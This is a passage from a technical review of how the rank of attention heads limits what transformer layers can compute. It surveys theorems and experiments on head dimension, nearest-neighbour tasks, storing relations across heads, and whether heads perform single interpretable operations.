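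Two dimensions are enough for each of the three tokens to attend mostly to itself. Suppose the tokens' keys have length 2 and point 120 degrees apart, and each token's query equals its key. The dot product of a token's query with its own key is 4, and with each of the other two keys it is −2. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ and the softmax, each token gives itself 97 percent of its attention.

This example assumes that every token can attend to every other, as in models that read text in both directions. With the mask that GPT-2 uses, one dimension is enough if the keys are 0, 1 and 2 in order of position and all the queries are large and positive. Each token then attends most to the latest token it can see, which is itself. One dimension is again too few if three later tokens should each attend to a different one of three earlier tokens, because the mask hides none of those scores. The later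 half of a text can attend to all of the earlier half, so the row-difference condition applies to that whole block of scores. A random masked pattern on 1,024 tokens still needs at least 511 dimensions.

### Narrow heads against heads of a fixed size

A common rule sets the head dimension to $d_{\text{model}}$ divided by the number of heads, so for a fixed $d_{\text{model}}$, adding heads makes each one narrower. Bhojanapalli and colleagues objected to this rule and proposed fixing the head dimension at some value $d_p$ and adding as many heads as the task needs. Their second theorem states that if $d_p > d_{\text{model}}/h$, then $h$ heads of dimension $d_p$ can compute functions that $h$ heads of dimension $d_{\text{model}}/h$ cannot.

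The proof uses a layer of wide heads that all share one QK matrix of rank $d_p$ and whose OV matrices sum to a matrix of full rank. Suppose a layer built by the usual rule computes the same function. When all the token vectors in a text are identical, the attention pattern doesn't affect the output, so the two layers' OV matrices must have the same sum. That sum has rank $d_{\text{model}}$, and each of the $h$ narrow heads can contribute at most $d_{\text{model}}/h$, so their write subspaces cannot overlap. One head's error therefore cannot cancel another's, and every narrow head would have to attend exactly as the wide heads do, which a QK matrix of lower rank cannot do on all inputs.

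The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the fixed-size layer has more weights. With a d_model of 512, eight heads of dimension 128 have twice as many weights as eight heads of dimension 64. The proof does not show how large the narrow layer's error has to be. It also works for any text of two or more tokens, so it does not justify tying the head dimension to the text's length.

The paper's main experiments used variants of BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. SQuAD tests question answering and is scored here by how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Both scores are out of 100.

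| d_model | Heads | Head dimension | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 336M | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 336M | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 336M | 90.45 | 84.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 32 | 130M | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 142M | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 128 | 168M | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 512 | 8 | 256 | 218M | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 12 | 128 | 193M | 90.25 | 84.2 |
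| 512 | 16 | 128 | 218M | 90.43 | 83.9 |
| 512 | 32 | 128 | 319M | 90.95 | 84.9 |

The three models with a d_model of 1,024 have equal parameter counts, and they get slightly worse as their heads get narrower. Their SQuAD score falls by 0.44 points in total, compared with a spread of about 0.1 between runs. Most of the training used passages of 128 tokens, so a decline below a head dimension of 128 fits the theory. But the comparison includes no model with fewer than eight heads (a head dimension above 128), so it can't show whether 128 is a threshold.

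In the other rows the parameter count grows with the number or width of the heads, so the improvement could come from size alone. Two of these models, one with 8 heads of dimension 256 and the other with 16 heads of dimension 128, have 218 million parameters each and score almost the same. Widening the heads from 64 to 128 adds 0.09 points on SQuAD, while widening them from 128 to 256 adds 0.73. If there were a threshold at the training length, the first gain should be the larger one, although a tenth of the training steps used passages of 512 tokens.

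The experiments better support a more practical claim, that a narrower model can match or beat a wider one. A model with a d_model of 512 and 32 heads matched the best model with a d_model of 1,024, with slightly fewer parameters. In separate language-modelling runs, models with a d_model of 256 and a fixed head dimension of 32 beat standard models twice as wide. Those runs used passages of up to 256 tokens, so the heads in the better models were far narrower than the paper recommends.

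### The advice to match the head dimension to the text length

Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended a head dimension equal to the sequence length. No developer of a current language model could follow this recommendation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepts about 131,000 tokens, roughly 2,000 times its head dimension of 64. Its QK matrices are 2,880 by 2,880, so raising the head dimension above 2,880 would not increase their rank further.

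In *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) listed prominent transformers from 2017 to 2024 and found head dimensions between 64 and 256, while d_model rose from 512 to as much as 18,432. They knew of no evidence that favours the usual rule over any other, and noted that it is built into PyTorch, the standard software library. *Leaner Transformers* (2025) likewise found no well-established guidelines for balancing the number of heads against the width of the MLPs and the number of layers.

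The proposal to choose the head dimension independently of the number of heads has been adopted more widely. In gpt-oss-120b, the 64 heads in each layer have 4,096 dimensions in total, more than the model's d_model of 2,880. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the total is about nine times d_model.

Models evidently work with heads that cannot produce most attention patterns. They need only the useful patterns, which are far from random. A pattern in which each token attends to a few others can need far fewer than $n - 1$ dimensions, and when the row-difference condition rules out a pattern, it may still allow a very similar one. Lee's finding that a few components explain most of the variance in a head's scores on real text also suggests that useful patterns need few dimensions.

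### A function that needs full rank

The first theorem shows that one narrow head cannot produce every pattern, but Amsel and colleagues pointed out that the many heads in a layer might together make up for this. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had earlier proved that one attention layer cannot solve a certain task about triples of inputs unless the product of the rank, the number of heads and the number of bits of precision is large enough. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna observe in *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, the notes to a talk, that this result does not rule out solving the task with enough narrow heads.

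They chose the task of finding a nearest neighbour to separate rank from the number of heads. The input is a query vector $y$ and $N$ candidate vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, all of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and the correct output is the candidate closest to $y$. The task resembles semantic search, which looks for the stored item most similar to a request.

A single head with $d$ dimensions can do this for any number of candidates. For vectors of length 1,

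$$\lVert x_j - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x_j \cdot y,$$

so the closest candidate is the one with the largest dot product with $y$. Set the QK matrix to a large multiple of the identity, and the score of each candidate is a large multiple of that dot product. The softmax then puts nearly all the weight on the closest candidate, and an OV matrix equal to the identity copies it to the output. Both matrices have rank $d$.

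A head of rank $r < d$ represents each candidate with only $r$ numbers when it computes the scores. If two candidates differ only in the other $d - r$ directions, the head gives them the same score. Another head can use a different set of $r$ directions, but the layer only adds the heads' outputs, and no head computes the complete dot product.

### How many narrow heads the task requires

The lower bound already holds with two candidates at right angles to each other. Amsel and colleagues measured error by the average squared distance between the output and the correct candidate. (Always answering with the midpoint of the two gives an error of 0.5.) To get the error below a small constant divided by $d + 1$, a layer of rank-$r$ heads needs more than

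$$C \cdot 2^{\,d-(r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

of them, where $C$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. With GPT-2's proportions, $d = 768$ and $r = 64$, that is $C$ times about $2^{470}$. For a larger error $\epsilon$ that stays fixed as $d$ grows, the requirement is milder, roughly $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads with constants left out.

The proof reduces the task to finding the sign of $x \cdot y$, where $x$ is the direction from one candidate to the other. It then breaks this function into spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do on a circle. Harmonics of higher degree capture finer variation. Because the task treats all directions alike, its variation is spread evenly over all the harmonics of a given degree. A rank-$r$ head can match only a small share of them, and whatever the heads do not cover remains as error. For $d = 64$ there are 45,696 harmonics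 of degree 3, and in the simplest version of the argument a head of rank 8 reaches at most 165, so covering them all takes at least 277 heads. For degree 5, the same calculation gives at least 8,064 heads.

The bound holds even if each head computes its weights by an arbitrary function of $y$ and the $r$ numbers for each candidate, so rotary position embeddings don't avoid it. It also holds if the OV matrix has full rank. The limitation comes entirely from the narrow keys used to determine where to attend.

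The high-accuracy formula rules out nothing for some choices of $d$ and $r$, such as $d = 64$ and $r = 32$, where the exponent is −2. Amsel and colleagues proved a stronger result for a more artificial target, a combination of $2d^2 + 1$ nearest-neighbour functions with different biases. Approximating this target with low-rank heads, even to a fixed error of 1/40, requires either exponentially many heads or exponentially large weights, while $2d^2 + 2$ full-rank heads with biases can approximate it as closely as desired.

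This limit matters for language only if a head ever has to compare tokens in all directions at once. The proof draws its points uniformly from a sphere, so every direction matters equally. If the candidates differed only within a known 64-dimensional subspace, one head of rank 64 could compare them perfectly. Lee suggests that the vectors of a single passage occupy few of the directions a head can read. If that is correct, text is closer to this easier case. In the talk notes, Amsel does not claim that low rank is a bad choice for most practical problems.

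### Low rank in trained transformers

Amsel and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with MLPs and normalisation, on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to output the farthest point rather than the nearest, because the nearest would have been the point itself. With one layer, only models with full-rank heads (rank 64) learned the task accurately, and even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. In most of the full-rank models, the trained QK matrix was almost exactly a large negative multiple of the identity, which is the theoretical solution adapted to farthest points.

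Adding layers helped the low-rank heads but did not close the gap with full-rank heads. The best low-rank model, with five layers of 128 rank-32 heads, did no better than a single layer with one full-rank head. It had 320 times as many attention parameters by the paper's formula, or 80 times according to its text. This comparison excludes one group of five-layer models, which seem to have had trouble training.

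Amsel and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2022), in which a transformer receives example inputs and outputs of an unknown linear function of 20 variables and predicts the output for a new input. They reran the original code with smaller models and different numbers of heads. Among models with a d_model of 48, those with one or two heads did much better than those with eight or sixteen. One or two heads give a head dimension of 48 or 24, enough for all 20 variables, whereas eight or sixteen give 6 or 3. That may be why the models with more heads did worse, though the experiment does not test this directly. The original model had eight heads of dimension 32.

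Widening one head cannot always replace adding a second, because a head of any width forms only one weighted average for each destination, and some tasks need two. In *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, Tesfaye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on graph problems. Models with two heads reliably found solutions for graphs with cycles, while models with one head struggled.

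### What a second layer can repair

The lower bounds cover a single attention layer. Amsel and colleagues showed that with two layers, heads of rank 1 can solve the two-candidate task by majority vote. Each head in the first layer compares the two candidates along a random direction and picks a candidate. Its pick is right slightly more than half the time, by a margin on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with enough heads the majority is almost always right.

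Counting the votes is difficult because the first layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the second layer receives only a mixture of the two candidates in unknown proportions. The construction therefore adds two dimensions to every vector to hold a label for each candidate. The labels add up along with the votes, and the second layer uses the total to attend to the winner and copy it. On the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads are enough, which is large but far from exponential.

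Training does not seem to find this solution. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, the first version of the paper, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) reported that adding such label dimensions to three-layer models improved them dramatically. But in the 2025 version, six extra dimensions improved accuracy only somewhat and did not remove the disadvantage of low rank.

The construction also works only for two candidates. It can probably be extended to more, but the model would have to grow with their number, whereas one full-rank head handles any number with the same weights. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can approximate the nearest-neighbour function for all $N$, however many layers it has. A counterexample would mean that depth can compensate for low rank. In their two-layer models, narrow heads became less accurate as the number of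 points grew, while full-rank heads stayed accurate. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because training can fail to find weights that would work.

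## How much a low-rank head can still compute

### Most of the weight on the right token

Heads rarely need an exact attention pattern. A head that copies a name from earlier in the text works well if it gives the name most of its attention weight, however it divides the rest. This is a much weaker requirement than producing an exact pattern, which can take nearly as many dimensions as the text has tokens.

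Suppose a head must attend to an earlier copy of the current token, which could be any of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries. Each entry's query must have a larger dot product with that entry's key than with any other entry's key. A real head would also have to discount the current position, which matches itself, but the calculations below leave that out.

Two dimensions are enough for this. Space the 50,000 tokens evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let each token's query equal its key. The dot product of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a token with itself and less than 1 for any other pair. But neighbouring tokens are only $2\pi/50{,}000 \approx 0.000126$ radians apart, so a token prefers itself to its neighbours by

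$$1 - \cos(0.000126) \approx \frac{0.000126^2}{2} \approx 8 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The softmax responds to differences between scores, so the head has to magnify this gap. The matching score has to be about 670 million for the copy to get 99 percent of the weight when both of its neighbours are also in the text. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't register the gap, because the numbers it can represent just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart.

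### Random signatures

With 64 dimensions the same task becomes easy. Give each token a signature, a list of 64 entries that are each +1 or −1 at random, and use it as both query and key. A token's dot product with itself is 64. With any other token it is a sum of 64 random signs, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A common estimate for the largest of $N$ such sums is

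$$\sqrt{2 \cdot 64 \cdot \ln N} \approx 37 \quad \text{for } N = 50{,}000.$$

This is slightly too high, and the best chance match in a typical draw is 32 to 34.

After division by $\sqrt{64}$, the match has a score of 8 and most of the other tokens have scores between −2 and 2. The exponential of 8 is 2,981, while those of the other scores average about 1.65. In a text with one match and 1,023 other tokens, the match gets about 64 percent of the weight. Doubling all the queries raises its score to 16 and its share to 99.9 percent. With the doubled queries, the match would still get about 96 percent in a text that contained the entire vocabulary.

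The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary, because each added dimension multiplies the chance of a false match by a constant less than one. With $d$ dimensions, the probability that two random signatures reach half the matching score is at most $e^{-d/8}$. A vocabulary of $N$ tokens has about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that come this close falls below one when

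$$d > 8\ln(N^2/2).$$

That gives 105 dimensions for a thousand tokens, 168 for 50,000 and 216 for a million. With 64 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, some pairs exceed half the matching score. But the highest score among all 1.25 billion pairs is estimated at 52, which is below the matching score, so each token still scores highest with itself.

A trained head cannot give 50,000 tokens arbitrary signatures, because its keys are a linear function of 768-dimensional vectors, but this task doesn't require arbitrary signatures. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the same random 64-by-768 matrix, they turn each token's vector into 64 numbers that behave much like a random signature, provided the original vectors overlap little. The general result is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection roughly preserves the distances within a set of vectors if its output dimension is proportional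 to the logarithm of the number of vectors.

A rough comparison is enough to find an identical token, because that token matches perfectly and unrelated tokens hardly match at all. Low rank harmed performance far more in the nearest-neighbour task of Amsel and colleagues, because the correct candidate is often only slightly closer to the query than the alternative.

### Sparse patterns with fixed weights

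*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) uses random projections to prove a more general result for sparse patterns, in which each token attends to at most $k$ tokens and receives attention from at most $k$. The same matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ serve all patterns, and the token vectors can change with each pattern, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed the text and chose the weights to suit the pattern.

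For a fixed precision, the head dimension needs to grow only in proportion to $k^2 \log L$, where $L$ is the length of the text. Precision here means that each unintended token gets less than a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of the weight of any intended one, and that the ratios between the intended tokens' weights are correct to within a factor of $e^{\epsilon_2}$. The result also holds with the mask that language models use.

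In the construction, each token's vector contains a compressed description of the tokens it should attend to, which $W_Q$ reads, and an identifier for the token itself, which $W_K$ reads. In a real model, the embeddings or earlier layers would have to put that description in the vector before it reaches the head. The theorem shows that a narrow head can carry out almost any sparse attention pattern encoded this way, but not that a model can work out the right pattern for a given text.

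The constants in the theorem are large. In one of the paper's examples, with a single target per token, $L = 512$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.15$, the formula gives about 3,400 dimensions, though 511 are enough to produce any exact pattern of positive weights on a text of that length. At the same precision, the formula gives fewer dimensions than exact patterns require only when the text is longer than about 4,600 tokens. In simulations with 512 to 3,072 tokens, the smallest dimension that worked was well below the theoretical bound and grew logarithmically in all twelve settings. For the example above, 300 dimensions were enough.

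A precision of $\epsilon_1 = 0.15$ is also fairly loose, because it leaves the intended token with only about 5 percent of the total weight. The construction gives that token about 27 times the weight of a typical other token, but there are 511 others. Guaranteeing it half the weight requires an $\epsilon_1$ of about $1/L$. The bound then grows with the cube of the logarithm of $L$, which is still far slower than $L$ for long texts.

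### Storing a graph of relations

A layer may also need to link particular tokens to particular others, such as each country to its capital. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) works out how many such links the queries and keys of one layer can hold.

The task starts from $m$ items, each with a fixed vector in $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, and a directed graph with $m'$ edges between them. An edge from one item to another means that the first should attend to the second whenever both are present. Given any subset of the items as context, the layer must find each item's partners within that subset, using the same weights every time. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension,

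$$D_K = h \times d_k,$$

where $h$ is the number of heads and $d_k$ is the head dimension. For GPT-2 small this is $12 \times 64 = 768$.

The main version of the model has no softmax and no values. Every head scores every pair, and the layer outputs an edge for a pair if the highest score from any head exceeds a fixed threshold. Adler calls this rule max-over-heads.

The lower bound on $D_K$ comes from counting. The query and key matrices contain $2\,d_{\text{model}}D_K$ weights. If each weight holds $b$ bits, the layer has at most $2^{2b\,d_{\text{model}}D_K}$ different settings, ignoring the threshold, and each setting represents one graph. There are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ possible graphs with $m'$ edges. To be able to represent all of them, the layer needs

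$$D_K \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2b\,d_{\text{model}}}\log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}, \quad\text{which is of order}\quad \frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

A longer proof gives a result of the same order without counting bits. It assumes that weights and vectors have bounded size and that a fixed margin separates the scores of edges from those of non-edges. Both proofs also apply to a version with softmax.

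Most of the analysis concerns permutation graphs, where every item has exactly one partner and is the partner of exactly one item. Specifying a random permutation of 50,000 tokens takes about 708,000 bits. One GPT-2 head has 98,304 query and key weights, so storing the permutation in a single head would take more than seven bits per weight. Spreading it over the twelve heads of a layer would take 0.6 bits per weight.

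### A construction that matches the bound

Adler also uses random ±1 signatures. Each item's key is its own signature, and its query is its partner's signature. If the item vectors are all perpendicular to each other, a single head with a dimension proportional to $\log m$ can store any permutation of $m$ items. But language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't all be perpendicular.

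Looking up one item's signature then also retrieves a little of every other item's. The construction limits this leakage by dividing the items among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads. Each head stores the partners of $d_{\text{model}}$ items and needs a dimension proportional to $\log m$, so the total is

$$D_K \propto \frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\log m.$$

This matches the lower bound for permutations up to a constant factor. For other graphs, Adler splits the edges into groups of at most $d_{\text{model}}$ and assigns each group to its own head. No two edges in a group share a source or a target. The total is then of order $(m'/d_{\text{model}} + \Delta)\log m$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of edges leaving or entering any one item. This still matches the lower bound if the graph is sparse and no item has far more edges than the average.

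### Why many small heads beat one large head

In a permutation graph, where each item has only one partner, several small heads store more than a single large head does with the same total key dimension. The familiar explanation for multiple heads, that a token may need information from several places at once, doesn't account for this advantage.

The reason is the leakage. In a head that serves $B$ items, the largest part of the noise in the scores is roughly

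$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}.$$

A true partner scores about $d_k$, and the noise must stay below a fixed fraction of that, so the head dimension must be at least of order $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$.

If one head serves all the items, then $B = m$ and the total dimension is of order $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. With $h$ heads, each serves $m/h$ items, so the dimension each head needs falls by a factor of $h^2$ and the layer's total falls by a factor of $h$. The total stops falling when each head serves about $d_{\text{model}}$ items, because every head needs a dimension of order $\log m$ to keep the signatures apart. For 50,000 tokens and $d_{\text{model}} = 768$, this happens at about 65 heads, which together would need one sixty-fifth of the single head's dimension, ignoring constants.

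This comparison covers only heads built from signatures in this way. As Adler acknowledges, a different design might let a single head do better.

The advantage also depends on how the layer combines its heads. If it added their scores, the heads would be equivalent to a single head, because a sum of QK matrices is one QK matrix whose rank is at most $D_K$. Taking the maximum of the scores prevents this. Only the head responsible for an item has to score its partner above the threshold, and the other heads don't affect the result as long as their scores stay below it.

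### Experiments with trained layers

Adler trained the max-over-heads model on random permutations of 64 to 512 items, with frozen random vectors of 16 to 64 dimensions and 16 items in each context. The measure of success was the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every edge and reports no false ones. As $D_K$ increased, the score rose abruptly to nearly 1. The smallest total that reached 0.99 followed

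$$D_K \approx 1.19\,\frac{m\log m}{d_{\text{model}}},$$

and this line accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the results. The best number of heads rose roughly linearly with $m/d_{\text{model}}$. In further runs with 128 items and up to 16 partners each, the required dimension grew in proportion to the number of edges.

A single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any size tested, for instance with 256 items in 32 dimensions. Leakage may not be the only reason, because a QK matrix in a 32-dimensional model has rank at most 32, so widening a single head beyond 32 dimensions adds nothing. The fitted line (with natural logarithms) puts the threshold for this case at a total size above 50, which only several heads together can use.

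With softmax, several heads still beat one, but the layer needed a larger total key dimension, as the theory predicts. In the signature construction, the true partner's scaled score leads by about $\sqrt{d_k}/2$, and the exponential of that lead has to outweigh all the other tokens in the context combined. The guarantee therefore requires each head's dimension to grow with $(\log m)^2$ instead of $\log m$. Larger weights would also widen the lead, as doubling the queries did in the signature example. Adler leaves open whether the extra factor of $\log m$ is necessary.

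Another experiment added values and trained the layer to retrieve a message from each item's partner. With 64 items in 16 dimensions, a single head's error stayed high no matter how large its key dimension was. With 32 dimensions, where the vectors overlap less, a single head was competitive and sometimes beat a layer of 16 very narrow heads.

The most realistic test used a one-layer transformer block, including an MLP, with frozen GPT-2 embeddings of 6,144 common tokens. The model had to store a random permutation of these tokens in its weights. Each context contained 16 pairs of tokens, with the embeddings of each pair added together at one position, followed by a query token. The model had to find the pair containing the query's partner under the permutation and name the other member. It needed to attend to only one position.

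Dividing the total key dimension among several heads gave substantially higher accuracy than using a single head at every total tested, from 64 to 512. The best models usually had four or eight heads and came close to perfect accuracy at a total of 512. Eight heads were too many at a total of 64, where each had only eight dimensions. Single heads with 256 or 512 dimensions either collapsed to nearly zero accuracy or levelled off at about 81 percent.

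The 768-dimensional embeddings rule out the rank limit as an explanation here. A wider head can compute everything a narrower one can, so the collapse at 256 dimensions and above cannot come from a lack of capacity, and training difficulty must account for some of the gap. Several heads learned the task better, but the experiment does not show how much of the difference is due to leakage.

### Limits of the max-over-heads model

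Taking the maximum makes unneeded heads harmless, but real layers don't do this. Adler's softmax version sums the attention weights of all heads, including those that store nothing about the current token. Its guarantee holds only if the context length is at least a constant multiple of the number of heads, because otherwise the stray weight from the other heads could make an unrelated token look like a partner. Real heads can reduce this problem by attending to a default token, but the model doesn't include one.

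The analysis also covers only one layer, so it leaves out lookups that take several steps. Its estimates of interference assume particular arrangements of the item vectors, mainly random ones, but the test with GPT-2 embeddings suggests that having several heads helps even without that assumption.

Adler suggests interference as one reason large language models have so many heads. The comparison with real models is loose, since the best layers in the main experiments had head dimensions between 5 and 24, well below the 64 to 512 of the models described earlier. Larger vocabularies and softmax both require wider heads, but other things that heads do, such as comparing tokens by meaning or position, might also require them.

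### Arbitrary lists and structured relations

The lower bound applies to a layer that must be able to store any graph of a given size. A much smaller layer can be enough for a particular graph. For example, attending to the same token involves 50,000 pairs, but setting $W_Q = W_K$ covers them all without storing them one by one. A single rule also covers every pair when each partner's vector is a fixed linear function $M$ of the token's own vector, because setting $W_Q = W_K M$ makes a token's query equal its partner's key. Attending to the same token is the case where $M$ is the identity.

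Relations between categories can require even fewer dimensions. Suppose one direction in the residual stream marks verbs and another marks nouns. A head with a single dimension can then make every verb attend to nouns by taking its query from the verb direction and its key from the noun direction. With 5,000 verbs and 20,000 nouns, this covers 100 million pairs.

| Relation among 50,000 tokens | Pairs | Approximate key dimension needed |
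|---|---|---|
| Every verb to every noun | 100 million | 1, if the model has a direction for each category |
| Each token to its own copies | 50,000 | 64, in one head |
| Each token to a random partner | 50,000 | 840, over many heads |

The last figure extends Adler's fitted line far beyond the sizes tested, so it is only rough. It suggests that one arbitrary partner per token would take up more than the entire key dimension of a GPT-2 layer. The same-token relation, by comparison, occupies a single head in such a layer. Short lists need few dimensions even when they are arbitrary. For 200 countries and their capitals, the lower bound is about four dimensions, ignoring constants.

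How large a head must be to compute a relation also depends on what the token vectors already contain. Adler writes that the lower bounds still apply when a model learns its embeddings, but the proof assumes that the vectors stay the same whichever graph the layer has to store. If training can fit the embeddings to one particular graph, each token's vector can include its partner's signature, as in the construction of Likhosherstov and colleagues. A single head with a dimension proportional to $\log m$ can then follow the entire list. The list is stored in the embedding matrix, which has nearly 40 million entries in GPT-2 small, rather than in the head.

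## What one simple operation means, and whether low rank implies it

People who say that attention heads perform one simple operation each can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

The weakest version of the hypothesis is that some heads do something nameable on some inputs. One well-tested head is enough to establish this. The usual example is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found that their induction heads still did this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary regularities of language could not help. Refuting this version would require showing that every such finding is an artefact, for instance because the named behaviour has no effect on the model's output.

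The stronger, single-role claim is that most heads each have one role that explains most of their effect on ordinary text. Testing it requires choosing heads without regard to how interpretable they look, and text without regard to what the heads are supposed to do. The claim is false if, for most heads, the best single description leaves most of the head's effect unexplained.

A result on a narrow task can't settle the single-role claim. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. For one head, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. On ordinary text the head was much harder to describe, and some of the examples did not involve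 places. This result supports the existence claim but leaves open whether the head has a single role.

The third version, the natural-unit claim, is that the right way to divide an attention layer into parts is to list its heads and their operations. The claim fails if another division of the same layer gives simpler parts or predicts the layer's output better. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested an alternative division in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results. They trained a model to reproduce a layer's output from many features, each using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head's pattern, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

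A head can also be too small a unit of analysis. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that when one head passes on information that an earlier head has moved, the pair has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and is best treated as a single unit.

### Who claims what

Claims in the literature often go further than the evidence cited for them. According to *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on combining different kinds of attention in one model, "attention heads serve as meaningful functional units". This is close to the natural-unit claim. The paper cites three types of specialised head and a group of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that perform one task, but this evidence mostly supports the existence claim. It also cites the finding that models can lose most of their other heads with little harm, but this does not show that each of those heads has one role.

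The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) states that each head "can be conceptualized as a specialist", but reports only that heads often acquire specialized roles. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) similarly write that individual heads develop "specialized, interpretable functions", but they list heads with several functions among their method's unsolved problems.

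Other papers reject the stronger claims. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises earlier methods of explaining heads because they "assign each head one name". In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues write that not all attention heads "exhibit clear functionality", and they replace each layer's heads with thousands of narrower units.

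### Why rank does not measure simplicity

A matrix's rank does not determine how simple it is to describe. The identity matrix has the highest possible rank, but its description is short because it copies every vector unchanged. A random matrix of rank 1 has the lowest rank of any nonzero matrix, but it has no short description. In GPT-2 small, specifying its input direction, output direction and strength takes 1,535 numbers.

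| Measure | Identity matrix | Random rank-1 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 768 | 1 |
| Shortest description | "Copy" | 1,535 numbers |
| Features involved | All | Nearly all, most of them weakly |
| Share of its effect that a short phrase explains | All | Almost none |

Description length comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "simple", but it depends on the language used. A GPT-2 head can copy only a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, and specifying that subspace takes 45,056 numbers. If the description refers to tokens, "copy the attended token" may be enough, because 64 dimensions can distinguish 50,000 tokens.

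Even "copy" is hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in the eigenvalues of the matrix that links attended tokens to logits. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it preserves, so positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens raise their own probability. But the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}-1 & 2\\ -3 & 4\end{bmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, and its top-left entry means that the first token lowers its own logit. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues also found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads copy something, but not tokens.

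Counting features avoids the vagueness of verbal descriptions, but it requires a way to decide what counts as one feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed choosing the set of features that, together with a record of when each is active, takes the least information to store. On artificial data with known features, the best trade-off between accuracy and information occurred at the true number of features. The notes do not show that real activations have such an optimum.

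Even if the count of features is reliable, a head with several features may still perform only one operation. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* interprets the leading singular vectors of each head in Llama 3.2-1B separately, and takes differing interpretations as a sign that the head has several functions. However, this method can split one operation across several vectors or mix several operations in one vector, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other and features may not be.

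Testing the claim that a head has a single role requires measuring how much of the head's effect one description explains. This share depends on the text used for the test and on how precise the description is. A description as vague as "moves relevant information" fits every head, so it doesn't help predict what a particular head will do.

### Four operations and one operation with the same rank

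Jermyn and colleagues looked for a measure that would show whether a head should stay whole or be split. They wanted to replace an attention layer with many simpler heads, and penalised each new head by

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range.

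Suppose a head handles four independent skip-trigrams, which are patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together make a certain next token more likely. Each pattern uses one direction of the QK matrix and one of the OV matrix. If all the singular values are 1, both norms are 4, and with $\beta = 3/4$ the penalty is $16^{3/4} = 8$. Four separate heads of rank 1 would have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total, so splitting the patterns across heads halves the penalty.

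Now suppose an induction head uses four directions for matching and four for copying. Its penalty is also 8. But any match can lead it to copy any content, so splitting it into heads of rank 1 takes one head for each of the 16 combinations. The total penalty is then 16, which is higher than the penalty for keeping the head whole.

Both heads have the same ranks and singular values, but one performs four operations and the other performs one. They differ in how the directions of the QK matrix pair with those of the OV matrix, and the rank of either matrix gives no information about that pairing.

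Jermyn and colleagues had trouble training the replacement layer, so they never cleanly divided a real model's heads. In their other experiments, they grouped features by which heads moved them. The group sizes formed a continuous range, though they had thought there might be many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. This suggests that no particular rank separates narrow operations from broad ones, although the grouping is only an indirect measure of rank.

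He et al. used units with OV matrices of rank 1, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the dimension of the queries and keys. A head may therefore need many dimensions to compute where to attend, even when it moves only one feature.

### From low rank to one operation, step by step

An argument from low rank to the single-role claim could run as follows:

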